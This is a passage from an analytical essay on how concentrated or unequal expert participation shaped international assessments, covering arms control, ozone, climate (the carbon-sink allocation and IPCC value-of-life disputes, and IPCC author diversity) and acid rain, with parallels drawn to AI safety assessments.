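A network can therefore begin in one country and still lead to international cooperation. It seems to help if people in the other countries can check the argument themselves. Soviet physicists could work out how easily decoys would defeat a missile defence, so they did not have to trust the Americans. Southern Mediterranean governments could not check French measurements until UNEP helped their laboratories take their own.

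Time also helps expert networks build trust. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash meeting and the ABM Treaty, and 13 between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began only in 2023, and experts who expect very powerful AI within a few years cannot count on having that long.

In all three cases, leaders also had motives that did not come from the experts. Rani calls this a window of opportunity, in which respected scientists give leaders another reason to do something that already attracts them. For the same reason, governments may find it easy to accept expert advice on AI-assisted terrorism but much harder to accept advice that would slow down their own companies.

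Governments' willingness to cooperate does not show that the experts who persuaded them were right, so the experts' claims need to be tested separately. Later measurements confirmed what the ozone scientists had said about CFCs. Strategists still argue about missile defences, and the United States eventually withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Some historians hold that many American policymakers never accepted the treaty's premise of mutual vulnerability and kept seeking an advantage.

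The concentration of expertise also affected which problems received attention. Rani and the arms control student both suspect that the limits on offensive weapons, which the superpowers signed along with the ABM Treaty, mattered more to the arms race than the treaty did. Pugwash probably had little to do with those limits.

The Mediterranean plan is the only one of the three in which an international body set out to spread expertise. The UN's AI panel has a broad membership but no laboratories to equip. The joint tests by AI safety institutes, with Kenya among the testers, are closer to what UNEP did in the Mediterranean. UNEP's work was easier, though, because water samples are cheap to take and no company could refuse access to the sea.

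## What unequal participation did to climate and acid rain assessments

When most of the people who write a risk assessment work in a few countries, they may overlook or misjudge something that people elsewhere would have noticed, which makes the assessment one-sided. Governments that had little part in the work may also distrust or ignore it, even if it is sound. Both have happened with climate change assessments. With acid rain, outsiders accepted assessments partly for political reasons.

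The best-documented climate disputes were about who was responsible for warming and how to value its damage. Critics in poorer countries mostly accepted the physical science, even though its authors have usually been the most concentrated in rich countries.

### Sharing out the oceans and forests

Oceans, soils and forests, which scientists call sinks, absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, had to decide how to credit this absorption to countries when it ranked them by their contribution to global warming in the 1990–91 edition of *World Resources*. It concluded that developing countries caused nearly half of global warming, according to Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. Brazil ranked third, China fourth and India fifth.

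*Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain 1991), from the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, kept the emissions figures of the World Resources Institute (WRI) but changed how the natural sinks that absorb emissions were divided among countries. WRI had credited each country with absorption in proportion to its emissions, so countries that polluted more received more of the sinks. Agarwal and Narain instead gave every person in the world an equal share, which removed India and China from the list of main culprits.

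As a simplified example, suppose the world has one rich and one poor country that together emit 100 tonnes, of which sinks absorb 50.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 |
| Emissions | 80 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Share of sinks, by emissions | 40 | 10 |
| Emissions left in the air | 40 | 10 |
| Share of sinks, by population | 10 | 40 |
| Emissions left in the air | 50 | 0 |

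In the last row, the poor country uses only 20 tonnes of its allowance of 40. The unused 20 tonnes offset part of the rich country's excess of 70, leaving 50. The poor country's share of the blame falls from 20% to nothing, although neither country's emissions have changed.

The World Resources Institute's method credited the United States with 2.5 billion tonnes of absorbed carbon dioxide a year and India with 0.6 billion. Equal shares per person would have given the United States about 0.8 billion and India about 2.8 billion.

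| Share of the gases building up in the air | WRI | Agarwal and Narain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.0% | 27.4% |
| Brazil | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| China | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| India | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| All developing countries | 47.4% | 33.1% |

Brazil did worse under the Delhi method because WRI had estimated forest clearance there at a very high 8 million hectares a year. That figure was for 1987, which WRI itself thought might have been abnormal, and other estimates for the decade were around 2 million. When Agarwal and Narain used a ten-year average, the developing countries' share fell further, to 21.5%. The choice of one Brazilian statistic therefore affected the result almost as much as the rule for sharing sinks.

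Neither rule is a scientific mistake. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so the ocean absorbs a tonne from India as readily as a tonne from the United States, which fits WRI's rule. Equal shares per person are based instead on a view of how much each country is entitled to emit. One critic in Down To Earth, a magazine that Agarwal founded, called population an irrelevant basis for dividing natural sinks, but saw justice in the political argument. A book from the United Nations University advised analysts to choose an index openly and explain why, so that reviewers and negotiators could challenge the choice.

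An energy analyst in California and a West German climatologist had already argued in a study for the Dutch government that emissions should be divided by population, so the dispute was not simply a difference in outlook between Washington and Delhi. They also found that industrialised countries would use up their fair share by 1999 if the count began in 1986, but had already used it up by 1986 if it began in 1950.

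Agarwal and Narain complained that the Dutch-funded study received no publicity compared with WRI's study, whose Washington press conference appeared on India's main television news. They did not measure the coverage, but the contrast suggests that location affected which analyses people heard about more than which ones they could produce.

### What a life is worth

The IPCC faced a similar dispute in 1995 while preparing its second climate assessment. Economists in Working Group III tried to put a money value on the damage from warming. They valued a life in rich countries at $1.5 million and one in poor countries at $150,000. New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995) reported that such values differed by up to fifteen times.

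The figures came from a standard method based on how much people are willing to pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. If people in a poorer town can afford only $1.50 each, the value is $150,000, so it depends on income as well as on how much people want to live.

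It can determine whether action against warming seems worthwhile. Suppose warming would kill 10 people in rich countries and 90 in poor ones, and preventing it would cost $40 million.

| Value of a life | Deaths in rich countries | Deaths in poor countries | Total damage | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million or $150,000 | $15 million | $13.5 million | $28.5 million | No |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 million | $135 million | $150 million | Yes |
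| $350,000 for everyone | $3.5 million | $31.5 million | $35 million | No |

The last value, a world average from one of the economists' own studies, applies equally to everyone. The answer is still "no" with that value, so valuing lives equally does not settle the question by itself. According to Times Higher Education, the IPCC economists eventually stated in their summary that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally.

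Willingness to pay is a sensible guide for a poor government spending its own money, because paying $1.5 million to prevent one death might mean losing the chance to prevent ten through clinics and vaccines. But rich countries had caused most of the warming, and the people at risk had not chosen it. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, argued that economists should instead ask how much compensation people would accept for the harm, which is usually much higher because income does not limit it.

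Meyer and Cooper belonged to the Global Commons Institute, a small British group that led the protest. They found other problems in the draft:

- It left out deaths from malaria and malnutrition.
- Its main source valued a hectare of Chinese wetland at a tenth of a hectare in a rich country, partly because it assumed that Chinese people had less use for wetlands as places of recreation.
- Its authors had adjusted the damage for local prices but not the national incomes by which they divided it.

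The economists had estimated the damage at 1.5% to 2% of world output in the year greenhouse gases reached double their earlier level. Meyer and Cooper estimated it at 12% to 130% in 2050. They changed many assumptions at once, including how much warming to expect, so the difference between the estimates reflects more than the values placed on lives.

In July 1995, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries blocked the economists' summary at a meeting in Geneva. David Pearce of University College London, one of the authors, told New Scientist that "we have no intention of apologising for our work". The IPCC published the chapter with a revised summary. In 1999 it added review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments on their drafts. In the next assessment, the IPCC's Working Group III acknowledged the controversy and described an alternative, applying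 one average value to everybody.

Geography explains only part of this dispute. Down To Earth reported that the economists included R. K. Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute in Delhi. One critic was Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, who told The Independent that the calculations were "ludicrous". Pachauri's presence did not prevent the problem, probably because the authors shared a profession and a method.

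They also relied on very few studies. According to Meyer and Cooper, the regional estimates came entirely from the economists Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, both members of the writing team. The two were in effect assessing their own work, and nobody on the team had independent figures to contradict them.

A money threshold can have a similar effect in AI risk assessment. Under the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe, a cyberattack that closed every bank in a poor country might not count, while a smaller disruption in the United States could. The study's threshold of a million deaths does not have this problem.

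### Evidence from the places that have money for research

Evidence on poor countries was thin outside economics too. Agarwal and Narain noted that WRI had estimated methane from the world's rice fields partly by using a paper on Italian paddies. WRI's figure for India was 18 million tonnes a year. Indian measurements suggested three to nine million, and the difference seemed to depend partly on the soil. These results were preliminary, but they show how an error can arise when nobody has taken measurements in the country concerned.

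The shortage has lasted. In 2021 Max Callaghan and colleagues mapped studies of climate impacts around the world and found less evidence for poorer regions. An IPCC vice-chair from Nepal said in Eco-Business' *IPCC vice-chair vows to give Himalayas attention they deserve* that scientists know the Arctic better than the Himalayas. VBIO's *Climate change*, a summary of a Carbon Brief study, reports that about 90% of the researchers who wrote the 100 most-cited climate papers of 2016–2020 worked in North America, Europe or Australia, and fewer than 1% worked in Africa.

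A region may have suffered considerable damage even if few studies record it, and the same is true of AI incidents. American, British and EU funders provide much of the money for climate research on Africa, and their priorities influence what researchers study there.

### How outsiders received the assessments

The most direct evidence of how a poorer country received global environmental assessments comes from India. Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?*, found that these assessments, including the IPCC's, had a limited effect on Indian policy. Global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent capacity to research them, and few experts from poorer countries had taken part in the assessments.

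Biermann's explanations are hard to separate. More Indian authors might have increased trust in the assessments, but would not have moved climate change above poverty on the government's agenda. Biermann therefore recommended a combination of remedies, including more participation, more research capacity and more attention to the concerns of developing countries. Biermann also preferred assessments that continue and adapt, like the IPCC's, over one-off efforts, because a body that will report again can learn from complaints.

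Eastern Europe reacted differently. Sulphur and nitrogen pollution from one European country can fall as acid rain on another, and since 1979 a convention on long-range air pollution has tied scientific assessment to negotiations. In *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, VanDeveer (1998) identifies the "peripheral" members of this system as mostly formerly communist states. They contributed less than the leading countries to the shared science, especially to research on the effects of pollution.

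Officials on the periphery still paid attention to the assessments, but VanDeveer found that they read them largely as news about where the leading countries intended to take European policy. When those countries agreed on what to assess and for what purpose, officials elsewhere concluded that rules would follow. The assessments therefore influenced countries that had done little to write them, but this compliance does not show that the officials found the science convincing.

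Governments outside the main AI centres may read the International AI Safety Report in the same way. A ministry in Nairobi could study the report's chapter on loss of control because it expects European or American rules on the subject, even if its own concern is mobile money fraud. Counting the governments that cite an assessment would not show whether they agree with it or are anticipating other countries' rules.

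### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Biermann and VanDeveer both published through Harvard, where researchers comparing many environmental assessments concluded that an assessment's influence depends on whether its users find it salient (it answers their questions), credible (the science is sound) and legitimate (the process is fair).

Salience, credibility and legitimacy all matter together. India had little interest in global environmental problems, so the assessments lacked salience there, and better science would not have fixed that. The 1995 chapter on damage was highly salient because governments were negotiating over who should pay for cuts. But the objecting governments saw the valuation as unfair and said the work contained errors, so it failed on legitimacy and credibility. The acid rain assessments were salient to eastern European officials mainly because powerful countries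 backed them.

A change that improves one quality of an assessment can damage another. In 2001 the European Environment Agency warned that widening an assessment's focus can reduce its scientific credibility. Government nominees may make an assessment seem fairer to their own countries, but other scientists may suspect them of being political appointees. The Safety Report keeps country nominees out of the writing, which protects its credibility but gives those countries less reason to see it as theirs. The UN Panel is closer to the IPCC, which considers regional balance when selecting authors.

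*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) quotes a contributor who thought that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. This is a claim about legitimacy, and it could be true even if a more diverse group wrote an identical report.

### Who writes the IPCC's reports now

The IPCC seeks geographic balance for the sake of its reports' content as well as their legitimacy. It wants them to be "not biased towards the perspective of any one country", as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) found that in 1990 only 11% of about 100 authors worked in the global south (Asia without Japan, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific islands). That share rose to 38% in the sixth assessment, which ended in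 2023, while the American share fell from almost 30% to around 10%.

For the seventh assessment, due by 2029, the IPCC has chosen more than 660 authors from 90 countries. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 42% work in the global south and 50% are citizens of a country there. As with the UN Panel, the global south's share depends on whether one counts origin or workplace.

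The United States has 55 authors, down from 74 in a 2018 count for the sixth assessment. President Trump withdrew American officials from an IPCC meeting in February 2025, and the government disrupted its usual process for nominating scientists. The drop in American authors explains little of the change in the balance between regions, since the global south's share would be about 41% if the United States still had 74.

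Rules and money helped raise that share. Each chapter must have at least one author from a developing country and normally has two or more. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A trust fund pays the travel costs of authors from poorer countries, although nobody receives a salary for the work. The IPCC's leadership can also reject an author list, as it did when it asked Working Group I to improve the regional balance of its team for the fifth assessment.

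These measures cannot fully make up for differences in national resources. In an IPCC survey, only about half of the developing countries that responded had nominated authors for the fourth assessment, compared with over 90% of developed ones. Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar in the 1990s, and Ho-Lem and colleagues in 2011, linked the imbalance in climate science and IPCC authorship to national wealth and research capacity. Ho-Lem and colleagues also found that, across the first four assessments, Australia and New Zealand had five times as many authors as the world average. Both countries had well-organised systems for nominating people.

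The global south category also hides large differences, since it includes wealthy countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Thirteen authors of the seventh assessment work at Saudi institutions, but only five are Saudi citizens. In the sixth assessment, countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied 14% of the authors.

### Influence over the text

Being on an author team does not guarantee influence over what it writes. Standring and Lidskog found that the growing diversity of IPCC teams had only partly reached the senior positions. Coordinating lead authors have the most influence because they edit each chapter into a whole and usually help draft the summary that governments read.

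Informal networks matter too. Corbera and colleagues found that, of the 20 Working Group III authors who had published most with one another, 85% had worked on at least one earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more. Their best-connected institutions included Stanford, an American national laboratory and an international research institute in Austria. Chapter teams also invite outside contributors to supply text and data. In the first four assessments, 90% of these contributors came from industrialised countries.

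Profession again matters as well as place. CIPS's *Whose Views?* points out that economists and engineers dominate Working Group III, while sociologists, geographers and political scientists have little part in it. The 1995 dispute suggests that an economist from Delhi and an economist from London may agree more with each other than with an anthropologist. Many authors from poorer countries also trained in the North or belong to networks based there.

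Such gaps can last a long time, as they have for Indigenous peoples' knowledge. IIED (2026), an environmental research institute in London, interviewed nine authors who had worked with this knowledge in the IPCC or its counterpart for biodiversity. It concluded that meaningful engagement was still hard to achieve, and recommended involving Indigenous people from the time an assessment's scope is set. Governments approve the outline before authors start writing.

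The people who chose these authors therefore changed who took part faster than they changed who controlled the text. The change still matters, because new authors gain contacts, learn how assessments work and can return in senior roles. In Tandon's 2023 analysis, the authors who have worked on the most IPCC reports include two from Brazil and one from Mali.

### Why the physical findings held up

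The IPCC's Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate, has usually had the smallest share of authors from the global south. According to Quartz, 68% of its 255 authors for the 2013 report came from Europe and North America. If geographic concentration distorted every kind of finding, this group's work should have caused the most conflict between rich and poor countries.

Unequal participation caused less disagreement over climate science than over climate economics. Meyer and Cooper wrote in 1995 that the drafts of Working Groups I and II had met no major disagreement. Meyer told Times Higher Education that Working Group I's report was "clearly a scientific effort", in contrast to the economists' chapter. An Indian statement, which the Global Commons Institute reproduced in a submission, called the cost-benefit calculations "absurd and discriminatory" but accepted the "decisive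 scientific evidence" as a serious warning about the climate.

The best-known attack on Working Group I's 1995 report came from an American physicist, who accused its authors in the Wall Street Journal of improperly changing the text after governments had accepted it. The disputed chapter supported the report's cautious conclusion that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2021, after author teams had become much more international, Working Group I called human influence unequivocal. Wider participation did not overturn the conclusion, although most of the added confidence came from better evidence.

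Physical findings are easier for outsiders to check than value judgments. Scientists in Delhi can compare a prediction of global temperature with thermometer readings, whoever made the prediction, but they cannot measure how the ocean's absorption of carbon dioxide should be divided between countries or what a life is worth.

Assessments are less reliable on local physical facts than on global ones, as the Italian figures for Indian rice fields suggest. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also misstated how fast Himalayan glaciers were melting and how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The Himalayas had been studied little, but scientists have measured the Netherlands about as closely as any country, so the concentration of expertise cannot explain every mistake.
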